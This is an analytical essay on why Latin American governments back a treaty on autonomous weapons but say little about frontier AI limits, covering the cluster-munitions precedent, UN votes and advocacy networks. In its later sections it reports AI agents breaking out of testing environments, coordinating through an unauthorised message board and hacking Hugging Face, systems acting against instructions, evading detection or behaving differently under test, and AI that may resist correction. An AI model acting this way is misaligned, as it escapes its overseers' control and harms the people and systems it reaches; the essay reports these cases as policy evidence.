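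All three treaties came out of frustration with a forum that worked by consensus. The CCW's first review conference amended an existing protocol on landmines but fell far short of banning them. In October 1996, 75 governments met in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. They did, and 121 states signed. Only states that had already committed to a ban could take full part in the final negotiations, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. Campaigners were also in the room, which annoyed an American negotiator who called it "a free for all".

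### The cluster munitions precedent

The closest parallel to the present campaign is the effort to restrict cluster munitions, which began in the CCW in 2006. Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many smaller bombs over a wide area. Some of the smaller bombs don't explode when they land, and these can kill people long after the fighting ends. In 2003 CCW parties had adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons after a war, but it did not restrict cluster munitions. Israel's heavy use of them in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 made this gap harder to ignore.

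That October, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked the coming review conference for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Their request, the United Nations' *Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument* (2006), was one page long. Several states opposed it, which was enough to block it under the consensus rule.

The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008) records the closing session on 17 November. The parties had agreed only that their expert group would meet in 2007 to study how humanitarian law applied to such munitions. Austria was disappointed but noted growing support for a mandate. India was content to let the experts finish their work. Australia would have liked negotiations but thought any instrument had to include the main producers and users.

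Norway, which was not one of the six, had meanwhile announced that it would host talks in Oslo, outside the CCW. The United States objected that separate meetings would not produce widely applicable rules, and that only the CCW brought the makers and users of munitions together with the defenders of humanitarian values. The Holy See replied, in effect, that the problem was too urgent to wait, and said it understood why others would try elsewhere. In 2023 the United States made a similar case against a parallel process on autonomous weapons.

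Norway recruited a core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru, so five of the six governments behind the failed proposal moved straight to the new process. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states set themselves a deadline of the end of 2008. Peru hosted the next conference in Lima in May, and others followed in Vienna and Wellington.

The organisers ran these talks differently from those in the CCW. According to Human Rights Watch, the core group wrote the drafts, took suggestions after each conference and avoided the UN practice of printing rival wording in brackets. To negotiate in the final round, a state had to endorse a declaration committing it to a treaty based on the draft. A two-thirds majority could decide matters of substance, but the 107 states that met in Dublin never needed to vote. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions by acclamation on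 30 May 2008, fifteen months after the Oslo meeting.

Four of those six governments (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) were also among the seven that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons in October 2026. Their diplomats know from experience that a treaty is still possible after a defeat in Geneva, and that what a government says on the last day of talks does not reliably predict what it will do. In November 2006 Ireland told the CCW that it would continue to seek an agreement there, and eighteen months later it hosted the conference that adopted a treaty outside the CCW. Brazil's commitment to negotiate on autonomous weapons "within the CCW" may also change.

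But the parallel is weaker in two respects. Cluster munitions had already killed and maimed civilians in many countries, and survivors took part in the negotiations. No comparable group of victims exists for the newer autonomous weapons. The CCW's failure in 2006 was also clearer, since it offered only further study. In 2026 it offered a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, which a cautious government can treat as a reason to stay in the CCW.

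China, Russia and the United States have not joined the earlier conventions on landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch argues that the treaties changed behaviour anyway. It reported in 2022 that members had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared cluster munitions, with no reported use by any member. Lithuania has since left the cluster munitions convention, and Lithuania and several other countries near Russia have left the landmine convention. The stigma attached to these weapons seems to restrain governments less when they fear an invasion.

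### What the tradition leaves unexplained

Several Latin American governments do not fit the pattern. Brazil, Argentina and Venezuela have not joined the convention that bans cluster munitions, and Brazil has manufactured them. Argentina also stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty, yet in 2022 it headed the list of sponsors of the draft Protocol VI on autonomous weapons. Cuba is the only Latin American state outside the landmine treaty, but it wants one of the region's broadest bans on autonomous weapons. Membership in the Treaty of Tlatelolco cannot explain differences within the region, because every state belongs to it.

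Tradition is more convincing as an explanation of why so many of the region's governments wanted a ban before drone attacks by criminals were common. They already had a way of thinking about weapons that harm civilians, and diplomats who had used it before, so they did not need to see the harm at home.

It also helps to explain why Mexico took AI in nuclear command to the General Assembly but has made no similar proposal on frontier models. Disarmament diplomats handle nuclear command and have decades of resolutions to build on, while other officials usually handle general-purpose AI. Chile, for example, sent its science minister when governments met in Geneva in July 2026 to discuss AI governance. An official whose main job is to promote research and investment has less reason to look to the Treaty of Tlatelolco as a precedent.

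Still, this tradition did not bind Mexico, which could have applied its disarmament experience to AI models if it had wanted to. Disarmament treaties have dealt with commercial technology before, for example through chemical weapons inspections.

### Who sets the agenda

Latin American governments have an equal vote in the General Assembly, but the hosts of the AI summits chose the subject and the guests. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states had no representation in seven major AI governance initiatives. Most of those states were in the Global South.

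A government that had no part in framing a problem may not feel much responsibility for it. If that is why Latin American governments have said so little about frontier AI risk, they are likely to welcome UN talks on AI and to raise the subject there once they have an equal say.

They have welcomed the talks, and Costa Rica and El Salvador have helped to lead them. A vote in November 2026 offers some evidence on whether having an equal vote also changes what governments talk about.

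### The Second Committee vote

In late November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The committee deals with economic and development questions, and every UN member belongs to it. The vote count comes from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

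The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civil uses of AI in development, and would support the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It would also require respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. It leaves out military AI. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented it as a text for countries that wanted a digital future not dictated by a few states and corporations.

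Most of the recorded objections concerned procedure and the UN's role. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States thought the text favoured some technologies and approaches over others.

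Latin American governments were divided over the draft, which Nicaragua co-sponsored with Belarus, Burkina Faso and North Korea. Mexico voted in favour, but asked everyone to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given to the panel and the dialogue. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real role in making AI and setting the rules for it. Paraguay voted against the draft, as it had against appointing the panel's members that February.

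Mexico's vote fits the forum explanation well. Mexico supported a central role for the UN even in a text from Russia, which had just helped block the autonomous weapons treaty Mexico wanted. Its caveat suggests that it cared more about protecting the new bodies than about Russia's resolution. Cuba's argument is almost the same as the forum explanation.

Paraguay and Argentina are counterexamples. According to a United Nations transcript from the committee's previous session, Argentina dissociated itself from every paragraph that did not match its foreign policy and said that the UN's central mission was peace and security and everything else was secondary. Neither government seems to be waiting for an equal voice at the UN on AI, so exclusion from the summits is unlikely to explain their reticence.

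Four weeks earlier, 163 governments had supported the resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, which has the same members and voting rule. Fewer than half as many supported the draft on AI governance. A majority can act when each government has an equal vote, but the voting rule does not ensure that a majority will form.

Countries also need money to send delegations. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second round of the global dialogue. Small Latin American foreign ministries have the same difficulty. A ministry may send one diplomat to cover disarmament, trade and AI, and that diplomat will spend the most time on the issues the government already prioritizes.

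The summits' guest lists cannot explain why these governments were silent on dangerous AI models in the General Assembly, which was open to them all along. Any of them could have tabled a resolution there, as Mexico did on nuclear command.

### Years of contact with ministries

Much of the work behind a disarmament campaign takes place in small meetings. Advocates supply legal arguments, remind ministries of upcoming votes, and explain the subject to officials who also handle many others. If advocacy explains the region's record, governments should be most active where such contacts are oldest and do little on subjects that nobody brings to them.

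The main regional group working on autonomous weapons is Seguridad Humana en Latinoamérica y el Caribe (SEHLAC), a network that lobbies governments to reduce armed violence. *Seguridad Humana en América Latina y el Caribe (SEHLAC)*, an entry in UIA's directory of international organisations, dates the network to 2008, the year of the cluster munitions treaty. SEHLAC belongs to Stop Killer Robots and is a partner of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the nuclear ban. Cristian Wittmann, a lawyer who has been a member of SEHLAC and of ICAN's steering group, lists the network among ICAN's leading organisations.

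The same groups appear in one campaign after another. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Who we are* lists the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines and Argentina's Asociación para Políticas Públicas on the board that the coalition shares with the landmine campaign. In 2025 the Colombian group and SEHLAC, in partnership with the Organization of American States, held a four-hour workshop on autonomous weapons in Bogotá for members of Congress and their staff. Speakers came from the Red Cross, the UN's mine action service and the Colombian foreign ministry. Legislators who already trusted these groups on landmines had some reason to listen to them about autonomous weapons.

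Stop Killer Robots has 301 member organisations in 76 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. SEHLAC is one of nine members of its steering committee. During the year, 41 parliamentarians from eight countries, including Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica and Paraguay, signed the campaign's pledge. The coalition also paid for campaigners from Argentina and Mexico to attend the talks in Geneva.

It does this with little money. In its first five months as an independent Swiss association, from August to December 2025, Stop Killer Robots received about 1.2 million francs and spent about 68,000 of that supporting national programmes. A few committed people with good contacts seem to matter more than a large budget.

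States have given the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) a formal role in promoting humanitarian law, and its lawyers advise governments that would never invite a protest group. During the cluster munitions negotiations, it circulated legal analyses of the draft and proposed amendments. When its president went to Costa Rica in 2023 to ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons, the officials who heard the request already relied on the ICRC for legal advice.

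### Paraguay as a test

Paraguay is an unusually clear example of how such contacts work. TEDIC, a digital-rights organisation in Asunción, joined the campaign in 2020, according to its *Stop Killer Robots*. In February 2024 the UN wrote to governments and civil society to ask for their views on autonomous weapons. TEDIC used the letter to bring together the defence and foreign ministries, the National Defence Council and the science committees of both chambers of Congress, according to its *We urge Paraguay and UN member states to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024). María Pía Devoto, SEHLAC's coordinator, briefed them by video.

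Later that April, TEDIC attended an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna alongside the minister who headed the defence council. Raúl Benítez became the first Paraguayan legislator to sign the campaign's pledge. In November Paraguay sponsored the General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which it had not done the year before.

The explanation predicts that sequence, although the sequence does not prove that TEDIC caused the change. The following year fits the explanation less well, because the government's support for the General Assembly resolution weakened even as TEDIC continued its campaign. TEDIC turned its office into an exhibition on AI and automated violence, drew more than 200 visitors and won a second signature for the pledge.

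Argentina is a stronger counterexample. Its government has long been in contact with the country's experienced disarmament campaigners, yet it withdrew its support under President Milei. Advocacy can help a willing ministry word its position and find allies, but it can do little when the president wants a different policy.

Campaigners also tend to go where officials will meet them, so a ministry with many contacts may have been sympathetic before the campaigners arrived. Sixty-eight campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica in February 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023). They chose Costa Rica because its government was about to host a conference on autonomous weapons.

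### Groups working on frontier risk

Organisations that work on frontier risk in Latin America are much smaller and newer. The best established is the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which advises Spanish-speaking countries on disasters that could affect the whole world. It had a handful of researchers when it introduced its team in 2023, fifteen years after SEHLAC's founding. AI is one of several dangers it studies. Its early work included a plan for feeding Argentina if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun, and advice to Spain on testing AI systems under the European Union's AI Act.

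Other groups mainly train people. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub runs courses for students who want to do technical research, and Condor Camp, which began in Brazil, introduces university students to catastrophic risks. Some of those students may advise ministers in ten years. For now, the region has nothing on frontier risk that resembles the working group TEDIC assembled in Asunción.

The contrast supports the explanation from advocacy, but Chile and Mexico signed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe AI risks without any large domestic campaign asking them to. A government can therefore acknowledge the danger without being lobbied, though it may need lobbying to do more than sign.

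The other difficulty is that at least one organisation did have access. The Future of Life Institute, whose president attended the Belén conference, published an open letter a month later calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No Latin American government took up the idea. But attending one conference gives much less access than years of visits to a ministry, and the institute was in Belén to discuss weapons.

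### The charge that catastrophic risk is a Northern agenda

Many Latin American academics and digital-rights campaigners do not want the region to prioritize frontier risk. They see it as a concern of rich countries and technology companies that draws attention away from inequality, surveillance, poor working conditions and dependence on foreign firms. Paola Ricaurte, of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, provided some of the theory behind this position in 2019, when she argued that data-driven technology extends colonial relations of power. In the Montevideo Declaration of March 2023, AI researchers from across the region asked for systems that reflect Latin American cultures and for stronger national sovereignty over regulation.

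The first part of the argument is that a few Northern governments set the agenda of the first summits, and companies that profit from AI helped define what counts as dangerous. The UN advisory body's figure on unrepresented states supports this complaint. The second part is that work on frontier risk takes attention away from existing harms. If a regulator's five staff learn to test models for knowledge of pathogens that may never be made, they will have less time to investigate a welfare program that is wrongly cutting off poor families now.

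Researchers in the region who take catastrophic risk seriously answer that a disaster starting in the North will not stay there. Covid-19 strongly supports their case. Latin America and the Caribbean have about 8 per cent of the world's people but recorded more than a quarter of the deaths. Crowded housing, informal work and weak hospitals made the virus deadlier, so inequality is a reason to prepare for catastrophes. The Observatorio's work on food supplies similarly assumes that Argentina could suffer badly from a nuclear war in which it had no part.

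They can also point out that the two agendas need many of the same tools. A regulator that can demand test results, inspect a company's records and order a product off the market can use those powers against a discriminatory hiring system or a model that helps to make toxins. The three Chilean academics listed the alignment problem among the questions European law leaves unresolved while writing about an ordinary national AI bill, and they saw no need to choose between the two agendas.

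There is little evidence so far that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out other concerns. Chile's 2024 bill concentrated on everyday harms, and at the summits access and development displaced catastrophic risk. The critics may fairly reply that this happened because people like them objected. Their complaint about who makes the decisions is better founded, and it would become more accurate if Latin American governments left frontier risk to Northern ones.

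The critique also may not explain much of what governments do. Cuba's speech in the Second Committee and the statement from the 2025 BRICS meeting in Brazil both echo it. But the governments of Argentina and Paraguay are among the most reticent on frontier AI risk, and they have no sympathy with talk of digital colonialism.

Autonomous weapons could have met the same objection. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Article 36 are all based in New York or Britain, and the campaign's secretariat is in Geneva. Latin Americans took up the subject by connecting it to things they already feared, such as biased policing and the reduction of people to data. The campaign has since moved further in that direction. Its 2025 report describes a "pipeline of harm" that starts when someone collects personal data without consent and can end with a weapon. The campaign now also covers software that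 recommends targets, but not models that escape control or help to make pathogens. People who worry about frontier risk have yet to find a similar connection, though the 2022 ransomware attacks on Costa Rica would be a natural place to start.

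## Whether backing one prohibition commits a state to the other

Consistency could provide that connection. A government that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons may already have accepted a principle that also supports limits on frontier models. A critic could put the argument like this:

1. Grave harm from machines acting outside human control justifies preventive law, even before anyone has proved that the harm will occur.
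2. Frontier models may cause such harm.
3. So a government that backs the weapons treaty for this reason should also back binding limits on frontier models.

The conclusion applies only to governments that accept the first premise. A government that wants the treaty for a different reason can oppose limits on frontier models without contradicting itself.

### Why the region wants a weapons treaty

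The Belén Communiqué is partly precautionary, because the governments called for new law while admitting that nobody could fully assess the implications of autonomy in weapons. But they stressed dehumanisation and accountability as their reasons, and neither depends on predicting a disaster.

Mexico still objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity. Eduardo Sanchez, a director general at its foreign ministry, told a forum in New York in September 2026 that "we cannot delegate matters of life and death to an algorithm," according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). On this view, letting a machine choose whom to kill is wrong even if it never makes a mistake. The objection does not extend to an AI model that explains how to make a toxin, because the person who uses the toxin decides to kill.

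The concern about accountability extends beyond weapons. The Belén governments feared that autonomous weapons would cause deaths for which no court could convict anyone. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If nobody ordered the attack, a court might struggle to find anyone with criminal intent. A government that wants someone held responsible for a weapon's unplanned strike has the same reason to want accountability when AI agents commit crimes that nobody planned.

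That reason supports liability rules more than it supports a ban. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), the president of the Future of Life Institute, asks for both. He wants companies to be liable for the harm their systems cause and executives to face criminal charges when that harm is significant. He also wants governments to license models before development and again before release, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities. A Latin American government that cared only about accountability could accept his liability proposals and reject the rest.

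Officials also defend the weapons treaty as a way to spell out duties under humanitarian law, and almost no comparable law covers frontier models. Having existing law to build on makes a weapons treaty easier to write, but it is a poor reason to think that treaty is needed more than one on frontier models. If existing law already restrains autonomous weapons to some extent and hardly restrains a model that escapes its developer's control, the gap in the law is larger for models.

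Chile and Mexico made the most precautionary case for the treaty, arguing in their 2022 paper that the risks were irreversible and that only a prohibition could avoid them altogether. Two years later both signed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks from frontier models, so they have accepted something close to both premises of the argument for the other prohibition. Chile has since elected a president who need not share his predecessor's reasoning. Mexico would have the most difficulty rejecting the argument, because its governing party has not changed and its diplomats have also warned the General Assembly about a catastrophe from AI in nuclear command.

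### Two ways to lose control

The argument is weak because "outside human control" may mean different things in its two premises. When Amnesty International welcomed the Belén Communiqué, it objected that an autonomous weapon cannot refuse an illegal order. People who worry about frontier models fear nearly the opposite, that a model will disobey a legitimate order, such as an instruction to shut down. If the first premise is about machines that their users cannot predict and the second is about machines that disobey, the conclusion does not follow.

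A critic can repair the argument by pointing out that in both cases someone starts a machine and then cannot foresee or stop the grave harm it does. The commander does not know whom the weapon will hit, just as the developer does not know what the agent will do to finish its task.

The repaired argument covers loss of control but not misuse. A terrorist who uses a model to get instructions for making a pathogen has not lost control of the model. To justify limits on such a model, a critic would need another principle, perhaps one based on states' duty to prevent the development of biological weapons.

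### Evidence of harm

In February 2023 governments had better evidence about autonomous weapons than about frontier models. Munitions that hunted radars already existed, while ChatGPT was less than three months old. By late 2026 that gap was much narrower. The evidence on frontier models now included the attack on Hugging Face and, the Center on International Cooperation reports, an OpenAI agent's access to a government database of health statistics, which Australia's prime minister disclosed in September. The same day, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a UN Security Council meeting that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In August, experts had said they knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people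 directly.

These incidents support the claim that frontier models can act outside human control. They are weaker evidence that such models could cause a catastrophe, because the ability to steal data does not show the ability to kill thousands of people. An autonomous weapon can kill a civilian with a single mistake. The possible scale of the harm, however, is a reason for greater concern about frontier AI, since a faulty border gun endangers people near the border and an engineered pathogen could endanger everyone.

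The second premise is only that frontier models "may" cause grave harm, and the evidence supports this. But many technologies may cause grave harm, so governments can reasonably ask how likely it is. Chile and Mexico cannot easily demand much proof, because they have argued that states should refuse to authorise an autonomous weapon when they have "less than full certainty" about its reliability and effects.

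If that standard applied to frontier models, it would ban all of them, because nobody can fully predict what a large model will do. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban autonomous weapons that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Most frontier models would probably fail that test too. But weapons are built to destroy, so an unpredictable one may kill people it was not meant to kill, whereas unexpected behavior from a chatbot usually results in a bad answer. A government can therefore hold weapons to a stricter standard in general without contradiction, provided it is equally strict about the few model abilities that could kill on a large scale.

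### Red lines for AI

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025 and run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, suggests what those abilities might be. It asks governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026, a deadline they will almost certainly miss. The organisers do not endorse any particular red line, but their examples include bans on:

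- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control;
- giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons;
- deploying AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction;
- developing AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation;
- developing AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful human control of them.

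A model that copies itself to another company's server without permission would clearly violate the prohibition, but "significantly improve" is much vaguer. If engineers use a model to write some of its successor's software, they could call that ordinary programming, and a critic could call it self-improvement. "Explicit authorisation" also leaves room for evasion, because a company could approve copying in general terms beforehand, much as a commander could approve a very broad category of targets.

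The rule on shutting systems down may be too broad. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot shut down every copy. Read literally, the rule could therefore prohibit publishing the weights of any powerful model. That would hurt Latin American developers who cannot afford to train a large model but can adapt a free one.

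Latin American governments called for "urgent negotiation" on autonomous weapons before they had a definition of them. The Belén Communiqué contained none, and the expert group agreed on one only in September 2026, twelve years after the first informal talks. A government might reply that it supports the weapons treaty because diplomats know what they want to ban, whereas nobody has defined the red lines for models well enough to negotiate. But governments could call for negotiation on models before defining the red lines, as they did with weapons.

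Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Security Council meeting that countries should begin with narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua). Such a ban would be clear and would place almost no burden on honest users. But the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits states from developing these weapons by any means, so a ban on using AI to do it would add little. The autonomous weapons treaty would also add little if it banned only what humanitarian law already forbids. A duty to test models before release would add more in practice, though it would also be more burdensome.

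### Verification and lost benefits

Limits on autonomous weapons are difficult to verify, and the draft Protocol VI does not provide for inspections. Some governments may think a limit on AI models would be impossible to verify, but if they accept those conditions for weapons, they cannot consistently insist on perfect verification for models.

The largest AI models are in one respect easier to inspect than autonomous weapons, because training them requires huge data centres that only a few companies can afford, while many workshops can modify a drone. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to write auditing standards and check compliance.

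Testing is less reliable if a model can behave differently during a test, and Bengio's remark about systems evading detection suggests that this is a real difficulty. An army may hide what a drone can do, but inspectors don't have to worry that the drone will change its own behavior to evade a test. Inspectors of AI models could reduce the problem by examining the company's records and computers as well as the model's answers, but companies would have to share secrets they would rather keep.

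The potential loss of benefits is the best reason for treating the two cases differently. Nobody outside an army or police force depends on autonomous weapons, but students, doctors and small companies across Latin America use AI models. A government can therefore support a ban on weapons it does not want and still hesitate to support a halt to AI development. This argument is good against the broadest limits on models but much weaker against a test for one dangerous ability.

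### Who has asked for limits

A recent appeal gave governments an easy way to support such tests. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland, with leaders or ministers from other countries, called for mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation of frontier models. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when models became dangerously capable. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, though press accounts put the number of countries at 21 or 22.

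No Latin American government was among them. The appeal was non-binding, and the leaders answered one likely objection by saying oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. The list does not show whom the organisers approached, but other leaders could still endorse the statement after its launch.

Governments outside Latin America were also absent. Of the seven governments that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons a month later, only Ireland had signed at the launch. Austria, Belgium and New Zealand had not, and neither had Brazil, Mexico and Panama. None of the seven was among the six governments that signed another appeal in Paris on 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which covers both misuse and loss of control.

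Ireland's signature shows that a government can support both causes. Kazakhstan, a sponsor of the draft Protocol VI, also signed the September appeal. So did Norway, which had helped Brazil draft the 2025 statement in favour of negotiations on autonomous weapons.

Several Latin American individuals and organisations have supported red lines. The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* include Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, Francisco Sagasti, a former president of Peru, and Gustavo Béliz, a former Argentine minister. The organisations that signed include C Minds in Mexico, Fundación Gabo in Colombia and the Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet in Brazil. The organisers invited individuals and organisations to sign, so the absence of governments is not evidence that they oppose red lines. Brazilian representatives also attended the campaign's workshops.

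Santos is the clearest Latin American example of someone working on both questions. He also spoke at the September forum in New York, where ministers called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Elders, the group of former leaders he chairs, was one of the sponsors. His support suggests that the region's disarmament tradition can extend to frontier AI, though a former president does not need the agreement of a ministry or a congress.

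### The charge against the summit hosts

Conversely, governments that warned about losing control of frontier models may not support a treaty on weapons that people cannot control. Britain and South Korea, which hosted the first two AI safety summits, were reportedly among the governments that resisted binding weapons rules in Geneva in November 2026.

The evidence for this is second-hand. Stanciuc cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats named Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and the United States as having resisted. The diplomats may have exaggerated other countries' resistance, and "resisted" could mean anything from refusing firmly to asking for softer wording. Britain and South Korea were not among the five states that voted against the General Assembly's October resolution.

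Still, all six governments had signed the Seoul ministers' statement in 2024, according to the British government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). The mismatch therefore also occurs among governments that have acknowledged frontier AI risk.

Britain has a good defence against the charge of inconsistency. The declarations at Bletchley and Seoul were voluntary, so Britain could consistently prefer voluntary measures in both fields. Neither Britain nor South Korea signed the September appeal for mandatory testing. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chairs the G20. If he seeks a binding agreement, Britain will find it harder to explain why autonomous weapons need only guidelines.

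Türkiye is more open to the charge of inconsistency, because it signed the September appeal and had opposed a legally binding instrument on weapons in Geneva that same month. It could answer that humanitarian law already governs weapons, whereas no comparable rules govern AI models. This is the same argument about gaps in the law, and it is reasonable but incomplete, because the existing rules do not settle how much human control an autonomous weapon requires.

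A cynical reading is that governments want binding law only where the burden would fall on other countries. That fits Britain, South Korea and Türkiye fairly well, since all three have substantial armed forces and arms industries. It fits Latin America less well, because foreign companies would also bear most of the cost of testing the largest models.

### Advocates who work on both questions

The Future of Life Institute links the two causes through human control. It co-sponsored the forum in New York on 23 September 2026 with Brazil, Mexico and other governments, the ICRC and the UN human rights office. The next day Aguirre published his demands on frontier AI, including the halt to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. The institute's founder, Max Tegmark, signed the call for red lines. ABC News reported that in November he criticised governments for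 agreeing to keep talking "for the 14th year" while autonomous weapons enabled atrocities.

The institute keeps its two requests separate even when it makes them in the same week. It asked governments at the forum to negotiate a weapons treaty without requiring them to take a position on frontier models. This separation probably makes it easier for Brazil and Mexico to work with the institute on weapons. It also means that neither government has had to decide whether its reasons for supporting a weapons treaty apply to frontier AI.

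Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has campaigned on both subjects for years. He helped the institute make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down. His main argument about autonomous weapons is that they can be weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker who does not need a pilot for each drone can launch as many as he can buy. His argument about advanced AI is that a highly capable machine pursuing a badly specified objective may resist human efforts to correct it. The weapons in the first argument do what the attacker wants, so a person could accept either argument and reject the other. In his statement for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Russell calls highly capable AI potentially the most significant event in human history and urges the world's powers to make sure it is "not the last". He is appealing there to the possible scale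 of the harm, which is common to both arguments.

Senior UN officials also raise both subjects. In a speech opening the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for worldwide controls on AI and warned about killer robots (Johnson, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). Three days after the Geneva talks ended without a treaty mandate, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported his new deadline for safeguards on AI in general. In September, Türk called for "red lines" on AI and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026), and two months later he repeated his demand for a weapons treaty.

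Many weapons campaigners keep the subjects apart and seldom explain why. One likely reason is that the CCW covers only conventional weapons. Raising escaped AI models there would give opponents another chance to call the subject too broad or poorly defined. Also, the member organisations of Stop Killer Robots agree on autonomous weapons but need not agree on whether a model could threaten humanity.

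Campaigners' moral reasons differ too. In its response to Belén, Amnesty International linked autonomous weapons to crime-prediction software because both can turn people into data for a machine to judge. That objection does not obviously apply to a model that escapes its developers' control. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots are not among the organisations that signed the call for red lines, although its organisers give a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control as an example of a possible red line. The Future of Life Institute is not on the list either, although Tegmark signed personally, so a missing name is weak evidence of disagreement.
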